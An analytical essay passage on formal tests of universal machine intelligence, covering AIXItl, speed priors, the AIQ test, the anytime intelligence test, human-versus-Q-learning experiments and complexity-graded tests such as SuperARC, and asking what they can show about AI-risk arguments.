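Hutter also developed a time-limited version of AIXI, called AIXItl, where t is a limit on computing steps per action and l is a limit on program length. The idea goes back to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* sets out how it works:

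1. Before its first action, AIXItl checks every string of a chosen length, l_P bits, to see whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its own expected reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits.
2. In each round it runs all of these programs for at most t steps each. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it can expect from then on. If a program runs out of time, its estimate counts as zero.
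3. AIXItl takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, so each round takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. With l = 20 and t = 1,000,000, that is about 10¹² steps, which is feasible, but 20 bits is less than three typed characters. The preparation takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, where l_P is the maximum proof length in bits, and the proofs would have to be longer than the programs. Even if 100 bits were enough for the proofs, the preparation would take about 10³⁴ steps, or 400 million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. Hutter thinks a direct implementation is possible for toy environments at best.

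Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program that meets both limits and has a short enough proof that its estimates of its own reward are sound. Here, "at least as intelligent" means that AIXItl's estimates of its own reward are at least as high in every situation. The theorem doesn't cover programs that lack such a proof, however well they act. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges this gap, which seems serious for today's AI because nobody has proofs of this kind for large neural networks.

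AIXItl doesn't give a score for other systems. The ordering in the theorem leaves two programs unranked if each has the higher estimate in some situations. AIXItl also isn't the top of a scale for agents limited to t steps, because it uses about 2^l times that many. Hutter notes that there may be no agent limited to t steps that is at least as intelligent as every other such agent.

### Do limited systems need a limited measure?

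A defender of these versions could say they suit real systems better than the Legg–Hutter score does, because people and machines have limited time. This is a good reason to penalize the agent for computing time. An excellent plan for escaping human control would matter little if a machine needed ten thousand years to work it out.

Results on prediction give some support for penalizing slow environments. Filan and colleagues consider sequences that some program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. They prove that a predictor using their version of the speed prior makes a number of errors that grows at most logarithmically with that length, so the limit on errors after a million digits is only about twice the limit after a thousand. If the patterns that matter in our world are quick to compute, we may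 lose little by giving slow ones less weight.

The agent's limits don't make its environment any easier to compute. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives strategic opponents and the chemistry of biomolecules as examples of environments that are hard to compute. Both matter in arguments about AI risk, and the singularity claim is largely about whether a machine could outwit people. Suppose simulating a person takes 10¹⁵ steps for each simulated second. An hour with that person then takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ steps, which adds about 62 bits to Kt. Such environments already have very low weights under K, because a program that describes a person is probably much longer than 62 bits, and Kt lowers those weights by a further factor of more than 10¹⁸.

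It is also unclear which computing limits to use, since a person, a phone and a data centre have different ones. This is a particular problem for premises about growth in AI ability. If we increased the budget every year to match the growth in computing power, a rise in the score from 0.5 to 0.7 might come from the larger budget, and the two scores would measure different things. If we fixed the budget at a set number of computing steps, the scores would be comparable, but they would leave out any growth in ability that comes from using more computing power, which is much of the growth people expect. A budget fixed in seconds would include that growth, but the score would then measure the hardware along with the program.

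### What exact values cost

Even when a value is computable, computing it may take too long to be practical. Filan and colleagues give methods that approximate both speed priors to within any chosen percentage. The method for Schmidhuber's version takes time exponential in the length of the string, and the one for the Kt version takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

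Suppose a ten-bit string has probability 2⁻²⁰ in Schmidhuber's version and 2⁻¹⁰ in the Kt version. Computing that probability to within 10% takes 24 rounds of the search described above in Schmidhuber's version, or fewer than a billion steps. In the Kt version it takes 20,480 rounds, and the number of steps has more than 6,000 digits. The difference comes from long programs. Schmidhuber's version penalizes length twice, so the programs left over after k rounds can add at most 2⁻ᵏ to the probability. In the Kt version, Filan and colleagues can only guarantee that they add no more than about 2/k.

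Faster methods may exist, but Filan and colleagues prove that none takes polynomial time for either version. They adapt Putnam's argument against computable forecasters. A sequence constructed to make a polynomial-time approximation fail would itself be computable in polynomial time, so the prior and its approximation should predict it well, which is a contradiction. Using a speed prior therefore doesn't fully resolve Neth's dilemma, since these predictors must also take longer to compute than the sequences they predict well.

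Approximating the probability of the next digit takes less time when the data come from a quick program. It then takes polynomial time for Schmidhuber's version and exponential time for the Kt version. Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor will do well when chance affects the data, but only for the slower Kt version. For Schmidhuber's version, they could prove good prediction only when the data involve no chance.

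An exact score would take even more computation, because we would also need the agent's expected reward in each environment. For a program, that means working through everything that could happen in an episode. We can't calculate a person's expected reward, so we can only watch a limited number of attempts.

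## The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient: estimating the score by sampling

We can estimate an agent's score by averaging its reward over a random sample of environments instead of adding up its reward in every one. In 2011, Shane Legg and the computer scientist Joel Veness built a working test that does this and described it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They called the resulting score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

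### Letting a coin supply the weights

The test works like this:

1. Toss a coin for each bit of a program, and stop when the bits form a complete program for the reference machine. (No valid program is the beginning of another, so it is always clear when to stop.)
2. Treat the program as an environment. Let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of cycles, and record the average reward per cycle.
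3. Do this for N programs and average the N results.

Sampling doesn't require computing K. If coin tosses choose each bit, a particular ten-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰ and a particular eleven-bit program is half as likely, so each shorter program is sampled more often without explicit weighting.

An environment can have many programs, however, and the coin may produce any of them. The probability of drawing an environment is therefore a sum over all its programs. The shortest contributes the largest term, 2^(−K), which is the Legg–Hutter weight, but the others add to it. Suppose environment A has only one program, of 10 bits, and environment B has exactly three, of 11 bits each. A has twice the Legg–Hutter weight of B, but the coin produces A with probability 2/2048 and B with probability 3/2048, so B is drawn 1.5 times as often.

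This change makes the test feasible. The C-test, an earlier test that needs complexity values, required running more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. Legg and Veness just run the programs they sample. They admit that they never know the complexity of any environment, only the length of one program for it.

Sampling also helps with complicated environments, which we can't test one by one. A random sample includes them in roughly the right proportion, so the average reflects their combined effect, with a statistical error that we can estimate.

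### What a sampled environment looks like

Legg and Veness's reference machine is BF, a tiny programming language created by Urban Müller. Its eight one-character commands move along a tape of cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, read input, write output and loop. Legg and Veness added a command that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance.

In each cycle, the test puts the agent's latest action and a history of its earlier ones on an input tape and runs the program. The first symbol the program writes is the reward, rescaled to between −100 and +100, and the second is the observation. By default there are five symbols, numbered 0 to 4, and five matching actions. The program `,..` reads the action and writes it twice, so action 4 always gets a reward of +100 and action 0 always gets −100. The program `,+..` adds one before writing. Since the numbers wrap around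 from 4 to 0, the best action is now 3 and the worst is 4.

Most sampled programs are harder to understand. Only about 40% have ten symbols or fewer, and a significant share have twenty or more. Once programs reached about thirty symbols, Legg and Veness found many of the environments "quite incomprehensible."

They chose BF partly because it is easy to sample from. They point out that a machine resembling the Lisp programming language would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. A moderately complex machine that included three-dimensional space and elementary physics could bring the test closer to the real world, but it would take far more work to build.

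### Other departures from the definition

No method detects every program that stalls, so Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90% of programs stay within the limit and produce output in every cycle.

They also discard programs that lack a command to read or a command to write. A program that never reads can't respond to the agent, so it gives every agent the same expected reward. They delete pointless code such as `+-`, which raises a number and lowers it again, and `[]`, which can loop forever, so the program that runs can differ slightly from the one the coin produced.

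In the Legg–Hutter definition, no environment's total reward can exceed 1. Legg and Veness can't tell whether a given program respects that limit, so they drop it. They considered giving later rewards less weight, but the agent has learned the most by then. If each reward counted 1% less than the one before, the first 459 cycles would have 99% of the weight. Instead, they use trials of a fixed length in which every cycle counts equally.

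AIQ uses one extra random bit to decide whether to reverse the sign of every reward in a program. Each environment is therefore as likely as its copy with reversed rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. So does any agent that ignores its rewards, such as Deep Blue or a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser. AIQ measures how well an agent learns from reward when it doesn't know in advance what earns it.

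### What the average converges to

As the sample grows, the average converges on a definite number:

AIQ(π) → Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) · V(p,π) / Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Both sums run over the BF programs p that Legg and Veness would keep. ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and V(p,π) is agent π's expected average reward per cycle from p in a trial of the chosen length.

If the agent is a program, this number is computable to a stated precision, because we can check in a finite time whether a program breaks the limit during a trial, and programs beyond some length are so unlikely that we can neglect them. The Legg–Hutter score can't be computed to a stated precision. A larger sample improves our estimate of the number in the formula, but it doesn't bring that number closer to the Legg–Hutter score.

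Raising the time limit would at least let in slow programs that the definition includes, and Legg and Veness expect better hardware to make AIQ more accurate in this way. If the discarded 10% would all have finished their cycles eventually, they might have given one agent +100 throughout and another −100, which would change the gap between the two agents by 20 points. Legg and Veness did raise the limit and saw no measurable effect, so most of the discarded programs probably never finish, though no test with a finite limit can prove that.

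Lengthening the trials, by contrast, changes what the test estimates. Average reward over 1,000 cycles is a different quantity from average reward over 100,000, and neither approximates a total reward that can't exceed 1.

Someone could give AIQ a single meaning throughout an argument about risk by stating the language, number of symbols, time limit and trial length, and keeping them fixed. They would then have to give up the theorem that AIXI has the highest score, because the best agent by AIQ is one whose beliefs match this particular set of programs and that plans for exactly this length of trial.

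### The agents and their order

Legg and Veness tested six agents, including Random, Freq and three versions of Q-learning. Random acts at random. Freq, like Legg and Hutter's simple learner, ignores observations and usually picks the action with the best average reward so far. Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to in each situation. Q(λ) also gives earlier actions some of the credit for a reward, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate.

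The sixth agent, MC-AIXI, is a practical relative of AIXI. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaced both parts of AIXI with something a computer can do. MC-AIXI samples possible futures at random, concentrating on the actions that have looked best so far, whereas AIXI works through every future. It also considers only models that predict the next bit from the last few bits, with probabilities learned from experience, rather than every program that might be its environment. One such model might look only at the last bit if it was a 1, and at the last two bits if it was a 0. Simpler models count for more, as in AIXI.

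About 2 × 10⁴⁵ of these models look back at most eight bits, and an algorithm can average over all of them in a number of steps proportional to the look-back length. More computing time improves MC-AIXI's planning but doesn't expand the set of models it considers. If rewards depend in a complicated way on what happened a hundred cycles ago, an agent that looks back eight bits will never learn that dependence. MC-AIXI's AIQ therefore isn't an estimate of AIXI's.

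Legg and Veness tried many settings for each agent and reported the best. They ran 10,000 samples per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs much more computing. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so they used several statistical methods to reduce the error without taking more samples. For example, they ran every program twice, once with the rewards reversed, and sampled more heavily from the kinds of program where an agent's results varied most, correcting for this in the average.

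In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents from lowest to highest score were Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. Legg and Veness expected this order.

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments and obtained similar results for the simpler learners. The figures are in slides for a 2016 talk, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*. The best scores of Freq and the three Q-learning agents were within 1.4 points of the originals at every trial length, although the programs were newly sampled. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than in the original at 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower at 100,000. Vadinský did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used for MC-AIXI.

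MC-AIXI's score depends heavily on its settings. Vadinský tried 840 combinations at 100,000 cycles. The worst group of 16 averaged about 27 points and the best group of 192 about 52. MC-AIXI is therefore a family of agents, and the claim that it beats Q-learning is about the best settings anyone has found. A claim that an AI system is more intelligent than a person would also need to specify the system's settings, since each setup is a different policy with its own score.

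### How trial length changes the ranking

MC-AIXI was the only agent whose rank changed when Legg and Veness shortened the trials. Its model of the world seems to learn slowly but end up the most powerful. Legg and Veness tried to modify the agent to score as well on short trials, but their first attempts failed. They also couldn't say whether 100,000 cycles was long enough for the more complicated agents to reach their highest scores.

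Suppose a quick learner earns nothing for the first 1,000 cycles and 50 points per cycle after that, while a slow learner earns nothing for the first 10,000 cycles and 60 points per cycle after that. Over 30,000 cycles, the quick learner averages about 48 points per cycle and the slow one 40. Over 100,000 cycles, the quick learner averages 49.5 and the slow one 54. Their averages are equal at 55,000 cycles.

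The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already raised a more general form of this problem in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008). He points out that agents need longer to learn more complex environments, so if every environment uses the same schedule for weighting rewards over time, even the best agents earn almost no reward in the most complex ones. He suggests giving different environments different schedules. AIQ, by contrast, uses the same trial length for the three-symbol program `,..` as for a program of forty symbols.

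The choice of interaction length matters for a risk argument. A machine that learns slowly but ends up far better than people might be harmless in a brief encounter and dangerous over years, and a single ranking can't represent both.

Legg and Veness also varied the power of MC-AIXI in trials of 50,000 cycles. Scores rose consistently as it simulated more futures before each action. Letting it look further back seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, but the error bars were too wide to be sure, and they thought greater depth might help in longer trials. Vadinský's results at 100,000 cycles don't support that. Among the better settings, agents with a depth of 8 averaged about 52, and those with a depth of 16 or 32 averaged about 50. Planning more than one step ahead made a bigger difference, raising the average from about 40 to 49.

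These experiments show how AIQ could support a growth premise on a small scale. We can hold the test fixed, give one kind of agent more computing power, and see whether its score rises. But the result applies to MC-AIXI, and other designs might respond differently.

### Hibbard's objection and the choice of BF

Hibbard's main warning is that, for any environment, we can choose a universal reference machine on which every agent's Legg–Hutter score is half its reward in that environment, plus an arbitrarily small amount. Hibbard's machine gives the chosen environment a one-bit program and puts a long string of zeros in front of every other program. Leike and Hutter's fork machine later used ten 1s in a similar way.

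It may also be possible to construct a machine on which all agents have nearly the same AIQ. Hibbard wanted to do this for the Legg–Hutter score, using environments whose past doesn't help predict their future. The obstacle was that the Legg–Hutter score counts each environment once, however many programs compute it. Hibbard remarks that the construction would work for a measure that sums over programs, as AIQ does.

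Legg and Veness accept that problematic machines exist, and call the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. They answer that a fairly simple and natural machine should behave sensibly. BF was the only machine they tried, and it behaved sensibly, so they hope BF isn't very special.

That is a reasonable reply to Hibbard's construction. On BF, about 60% of the sampled programs are longer than ten symbols, so no single environment can have close to half the weight. If simple machines commonly produced absurd rankings, the first one tested would probably have produced them too. But this gives little reason to think that two ordinary machines would rank a pair of capable agents the same way.

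Legg and Veness also made small changes to BF. They tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, enlarged the observations, and swapped the order of reward and observation. All the agents learned more slowly with more symbols or larger observations, but the results were otherwise much the same.

Vadinský confirmed this for the observations but not for the number of symbols. As the number of symbols increased, every agent except Freq scored lower, MC-AIXI's score fell the most, and the ranking of the agents changed. This may be partly because Vadinský used the same settings on every version of BF, and those settings may have suited five symbols. The number of symbols also sets the number of actions, so an agent with 20 symbols has more to try before it finds the right one. Even so, adding symbols is a far smaller change than switching to another programming language, and it reversed a ranking.

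Hibbard recommended basing the measure on an ordinary numerical programming language. People often predict what will happen by recognising that a situation resembles an earlier one, and numbers make similarity easy to define. If pushing a door gently opens it a little, pushing harder will probably open it further. BF's symbols are poorly suited to this kind of prediction because they wrap round. With five symbols, action 4 can be the best choice and action 0 the worst, or they can be next to each other.

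### Is the expected order good evidence?

Legg and Veness argue that the scores behaved sensibly in all their tests, because agents they expected to be more intelligent had higher AIQs. They add that experiments cannot show that a test of intelligence is correct, only that the theory behaves as expected when approximated.

Part of the ranking was almost guaranteed, because Q(0) is just Q(λ) with λ set to zero. If we try enough settings of both and report the best, Q(λ) can do worse than Q(0) only by chance. The result for MC-AIXI is more informative, since a complicated agent might have performed badly in small, strange environments. But MC-AIXI lost first place in the shorter trials, which Legg and Veness explained by saying that it learns slowly. The explanation is plausible, but they would also have found it sensible if MC-AIXI had come first at every length, so their expectations aren't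 much of a check on the test.

The order is good evidence that AIQ can detect large differences between simple learning programs, because we already had a fair idea of how those programs compared. But we don't know even roughly how a large AI system compares with a person across all BF environments, so we couldn't tell a sensible result from a misleading one.

### Newer agents, and people

*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compares Q-learning with two newer methods, Vanilla Policy Gradient and the faster-learning Proximal Policy Optimisation. Both newer methods use deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. With enough training, all three methods reached similar maximum scores. The large differences were at short training times, when the newer methods scored lower.

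Vadinský and Zeman take these findings as a sign that the test is useful, but the findings could also mean that it has a low ceiling. Q-learning dates from 1989, and neural networks can handle far more complicated problems, yet the test hardly separates the two kinds of agent in the long run. Vadinský suggested in 2018 that the differences between agents were small because the test might not be complex enough. Nobody knows the highest AIQ an agent can achieve, but it is below 100, because some programs give rewards purely by chance. If it were 60, a system far more intelligent than any person could score only about eight points higher than the best MC-AIXI settings.

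Nobody seems to have published an AIQ for a large language model. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which tests such systems, cites Legg and Veness but uses a C-test, in which the questions are sequences and the agent doesn't interact with anything. The amount of computing required may be one reason. A full test with 10,000 programs and 100,000 cycles each requires a billion decisions, and a language model needs a lot of computing for each one. Shorter trials would be feasible, but the ranking of MC-AIXI changed in shorter trials.

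A person would have even more trouble, because making a billion decisions at one a second for eight hours a day would take about 95 years. When Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with a Q-learning program in 2011, they used much smaller environments, with three to nine states.

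## The anytime intelligence test and its comparison of humans with a learning program

The small environments that Insa-Cabrera's group gave to people came from a more ambitious test, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). It was meant for any system, fast or slow, including a person, an ape, a robot or an extraterrestrial. They called it an anytime test because an examiner could stop it at any moment and get an estimate of the system's intelligence, and a longer test would give a better estimate. They expected that the world would eventually need such tests to tell when it had reached the "Technological Singularity", which they defined as the point where a species can build a system as intelligent as itself.

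### Repairing the definition

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agree with Legg and Hutter that intelligence is good performance in a variety of environments. They think the definition has several faults as a test and propose a change for each.

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| Nobody can compute K | Use a relative of Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the environment's slowest response to its program length |
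| There are infinitely many environments | Draw a finite sample and never use the same environment twice |
| Each environment goes on forever | Stop after a limited time |
| Some environments give the same rewards whatever the agent does | Admit only environments where the agent can always still affect its rewards |
| Rewards are never negative, so random behaviour earns something | Let rewards run from −1 to 1, and admit only environments where random behaviour earns zero on average |
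| Total reward can't exceed 1, so most of it tends to come early | Drop the limit and average the rewards |
| A very slow agent can score as well as a fast one | Limit the agent by the clock |
| The simplest environments have most of the weight | Adjust the complexity to the agent |

(Legg and Veness credit them in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* with the idea that random behaviour should score zero.)

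On the last fault, they estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight. On a reference machine where this estimate is right, the score would depend very little on how an agent copes with complicated environments.

If the score were just the average reward, an agent could cheat by acting quickly and at random until its average happened to be positive, and then stopping. To prevent this, the test drops more of an agent's actions from the average the longer the agent is idle, starting with the latest. Suppose an agent acts once a second, receives −1, +1 and +1, and stops with an average of 1/3. After four seconds only its first two actions count, and its average is 0. After six seconds only the first counts, and its average is −1. After ten seconds none count, and its score is 0.

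### How the difficulty adapts

The examiner knows nothing in advance about the agent's ability or speed, so the test starts with the simplest environments and very little time:

1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time allowed to one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment with a complexity at or just below the current level. If there are none left, raise the level by 1.
3. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward.
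4. Change the level in proportion to the reward. A reward of 1 raises it by half, a reward of −1 halves it, and a reward of 0 leaves it alone.
5. Increase the time allowed by half and return to step 2.

The agent's score is the average of all the recorded rewards.

Step 4 also prevents agents from gaming the test. If any negative reward lowered the level by a full step, an agent could score nearly 1 in an easy environment, deliberately score −0.01 in the next to return to an easy one, and average about 0.5 without ever facing a hard problem. With a proportional change, a reward of −0.01 lowers the level by only 0.5%, so an agent has to lose a lot of reward to get easier environments.

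The test begins with very short time limits, which put slow agents at a disadvantage. Someone who needs a second for each action can't act at all in the first 35 environments, which take only about three seconds in total but each count as a zero. A 21-minute test covers 50 environments, so even a perfect player at this speed can't score more than 15/50, or 0.3. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that slow agents collect many zeros, and say that speed matters less in a longer test. But the time allowed grows by half with each environment, so raising the maximum score to 0.5 would take 70 environments and about 49 days.

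They say an examiner who knows something about the agent can start with a longer time. They also offer a version that counts actions instead of seconds. Using one of these variants for people and the original for machines would measure two different things.

A higher complexity level doesn't guarantee a harder environment. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two possible actions that is trivial unless the agent performs one particular sequence of them. If the sequence is 20 actions long, an agent acting at random has about one chance in a million of finding the difficult part, so the environment will usually look simple despite its high complexity.

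### What the score estimates

In most adaptive exams, the questions get harder until the candidate gets about half of them wrong, and the score is the difficulty reached. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead use the average reward as the score and treat the complexity level as extra information about how the test went.

This choice creates a problem for long tests, because the level keeps rising as long as the agent earns positive rewards. If every agent's rewards faded to zero as environments became more complex, every score would approach zero in a long enough test, and the test would no longer distinguish good agents from bad ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that this won't happen, because complex environments contain many simple patterns, and an agent slightly better than random can always exploit some of them. But they note that their argument needs a condition that is still unconfirmed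 for their measure of complexity.

If the score converges, its limit is roughly the agent's average reward in extremely complex environments. The Legg–Hutter score depends mainly on simple environments, so an agent could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The anytime test is therefore better understood as a rival definition of intelligence than as an approximation of the Legg–Hutter score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe would probably accept this, since they hold that a general, formal test of intelligence defines it.

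### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built a simplified version of the test and gave it to 20 people and a program. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The program used basic Q-learning, which takes only a few lines of code.

Each environment was a small map of three to nine cells. The player moved between cells along with two other characters, Good and Evil. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. Both repeated the same fixed list of moves, such as 201210200, where each digit stands for one available move, but they started in different cells. Players had to work out from the rewards which character was which. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen, while the Q-learning program received the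 same information as data.

Each test consisted of seven environments, one of each size, lasting from 20 steps for the smallest to 80 for the largest. The 350 steps would take a little over 20 minutes at the four seconds per step that the researchers allowed for. Each of the 20 tests was given to one person and to Q-learning, producing 140 results for people and 140 for Q-learning.

The researchers estimated an environment's complexity by compressing its list of moves with ordinary file-compression software. One list of 26 moves compressed to a length of 19. This estimate of K is crude because it leaves out the map and because much of the compressed length of such a short list is file-format overhead.

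| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (from −1 to 1) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |
| Map sizes at which that correlation was statistically significant | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Q-learning did slightly better than people, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.506). This doesn't show that the two were equal, since the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning. Both did worse in more complex environments, as the theory predicts, though the pattern was weaker for people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that this may be because people remembered earlier environments, while the program started afresh each time.

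### Human-level intelligence in 2011

If we define intelligence as the score on this test, a program of a few lines had reached human level by 2011. The singularity, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define it, would then have happened in 1989, when Q-learning was invented, and gone unnoticed until 2011.

If a risk argument adopted this definition, its premise comparing machines with humans would have one clear meaning and some supporting evidence, but its other premises would be false. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and Q-learning can't design anything. The singularity claim says that humans could not control a superintelligent machine, but people can easily control Q-learning. Even a program that scored far above people on these maps would only have shown that it was good at following the agent called Good and avoiding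 the one called Evil.

The researchers did not accept the literal reading. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues write that they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and conclude that the results don't reflect the real difference between it and people. They offer several explanations:

- The environments were much narrower than the theory requires. Good and Evil never reacted to anything, and the researchers did not generate their behaviour with a general programming language.
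- The conditions favoured the program. The researchers chose Q-learning's two main settings by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps each, which comes to four billion steps of practice on environments of this kind. The people got a page of instructions.
- The test may have been too small, with too few complex environments and too little time in each.

The researchers thought that a longer test might increase Q-learning's lead over people, because Q-learning needs many steps to learn and some participants found the patterns in the most complex environments very difficult. A longer test would also be hard to run, since 10,000 steps in a single environment would take a person about 11 hours.

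### A bad approximation or a surprising truth?

In the master's thesis *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) checks whether the difference in scores between people and Q-learning matches the expected difference. This is a normal way to check a new instrument. We would reject a thermometer that showed ice as hotter than boiling water, however good the theory behind it.

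The same group also tried the method on easier cases. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) compares Q-learning with a program that moves at random, a follower that steps towards Good whenever Good is in a neighbouring cell, and an "oracle" that knows where Good will go next. In one eight-cell environment, the random program averaged 0 after 10,000 steps, the follower about 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83. This is the right order for the random program, the follower and the oracle, because each has an advantage over the one before.

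We have no such assurance about people and Q-learning. We are confident that people are more intelligent in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't tell us that they have a higher Legg–Hutter score, and Legg and Hutter themselves wondered about this. So there are at least three possible explanations for the result:

1. People have a much higher Legg–Hutter score than Q-learning, and the test is a poor approximation.
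2. Their Legg–Hutter scores really are similar, and the test got this right.
3. Their Legg–Hutter scores are similar, but the test got this right only by luck.

We can't calculate the Legg–Hutter scores of humans and Q-learning, but we can work out how much of the total weight the test would have to cover to guarantee which score is higher. Q-learning's lead over humans was 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same range as the Legg–Hutter score. Even if that lead were exact, the tested kind of environment would need about 99% of the total weight to guarantee that the rest couldn't reverse it. Nobody knows the real share, but it is probably tiny because the test's maps are such a special case.

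This is a good reason to think that the result is weak evidence about Legg–Hutter scores, and it applies regardless of who won. If people had averaged 0.6 and Q-learning 0.2, the test would have covered just as little of the weight. But the researchers would probably have taken that result as a sign that the test worked, because they expected it. If we keep a test only when it confirms what we already believe about people and machines, we can't also use it as evidence for that belief.

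As with AIQ, a test that ranks the easy cases correctly may still be wrong about the disputed cases that matter in a risk argument.

Researchers could make the test more like the definition, one step at a time, and see whether the ranking settles. If people pulled further ahead each time the characters became more reactive and the patterns richer, the first explanation would look more likely. That wouldn't prove it, because a ranking can stay the same for a long time and then reverse.

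### What the group concluded later

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, return to the experiment and add more explanations. The test didn't adapt to the player, contained no noise and involved no social behaviour. They conclude that the prototype may still be universal, in the sense that any kind of agent can take it, but that "it does not measure intelligence properly".

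The absence of social behaviour may be the most important of these for arguments about risk, which are largely about whether machines could outwit us. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe pointed out in 2010 that environments containing intelligent beings are so complex that a random sample would almost never include one. They cite a 2007 study in which children and chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with the physical world, but the children were better at dealing with the social world. A test without other minds could therefore miss much of what distinguishes people from other animals, and perhaps from simple programs.

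According to the anYnt project's web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the group later proposed a "more realistic" way of choosing environments, called the Darwin–Wallace distribution, and ran experiments on competition and cooperation. This would bring a test closer to what we care about but take it further from the Legg–Hutter score.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also discuss the interface between the agent and the task. They describe Kate Allatt, a patient with locked-in syndrome whom others assumed to be in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Blinking let her show an ability she already had. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a more universal test has to try many configurations and keep the agent's best result.

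On that view, a score that a person or machine gets with one particular screen, set of symbols and time limit is only a minimum. To show that a machine is more intelligent than a person, we would need to know that no other interface would raise the person's score above the machine's. Trying more interfaces can't show this, because it can only raise the minimum.

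## SuperARC and C-test ONE: testing language models with estimated complexity

Researchers have also tested intelligence with questions instead of environments, using estimates of complexity to grade the questions by difficulty. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built the first such test, the C-test, in 1998. Candidates continue a series of letters produced by a program on a very simple computer. The researchers measured the difficulty of a series by trying short programs in turn and taking the shortest one that produced it, with an allowance for its running time, as in Levin's Kt. They accepted a series only if no other program of similar length fitted the letters shown and continued differently. *Artificiality's First Exam* gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that fails this requirement, because "the nth letter n times" predicts another c, while "one a, then each letter twice" predicts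 d. Legg and Hutter add that the requirement makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) criticizes the C-test as static, since candidates never choose an action that affects what happens next.

Two tests from 2026, SuperARC and C-test ONE, apply the same idea to large language models. They estimate complexity in very different ways.

### Counting what small machines print

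*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues) comes from Hector Zenil's research group at King's College London. It estimates Kolmogorov complexity with two methods the group had developed earlier.

The first, the Coding Theorem Method, relies on random programs printing simple strings more often than complicated ones. A string's K differs by at most a constant from −log₂ of the probability that a random program prints it. The researchers run a large number of small Turing machines, count how often each string comes out, and take −log₂ of that frequency as the estimate of K. If one in 1,024 of the printed strings is 0101, the estimate for 0101 is 10 bits, while a string that comes out one time in a million gets about 20 bits.

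The machines are small enough that the researchers can tell which ones will never stop. That limits the method to short strings, where the constant matters most, as it does in the invariance theorem. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) mainly examine whether language models approximate Solomonoff prediction. They accept that the estimates depend on the machine but report that natural machines generally give values that agree.

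The second method, the Block Decomposition Method, extends the first to longer strings. We cut the string into short blocks, look up the estimate for each different block, and add the base-2 logarithm of the number of times that block appears. If the string is a single block repeated 1,000 times, and that block has an estimate of 25 bits, the total is about 25 + 10 = 35 bits.

If the blocks don't overlap, this formula ignores their order. Suppose one string consists of 500 copies of block A followed by 500 copies of block B, and another contains the same thousand blocks in random order. If each block is assigned 25 bits, the method gives both strings about 68 bits. That is reasonable for the first string, but almost any string of the second kind needs about 1,000 bits just to record the order. The estimate can also be much too high. For example, the method, like a file compressor, would miss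 the pattern in the digits of π.

We saw that running programs side by side gives estimates of K that are never too low, but the block method's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that the block method behaves like a purely statistical measure over long distances, and that changing the block size can change which of two sequences counts as more complex. They argue that their conclusions depend only on coarse patterns, and that the models failed mostly on short sequences, where the estimates are most accurate.

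### Formulas for a hundred binary sequences

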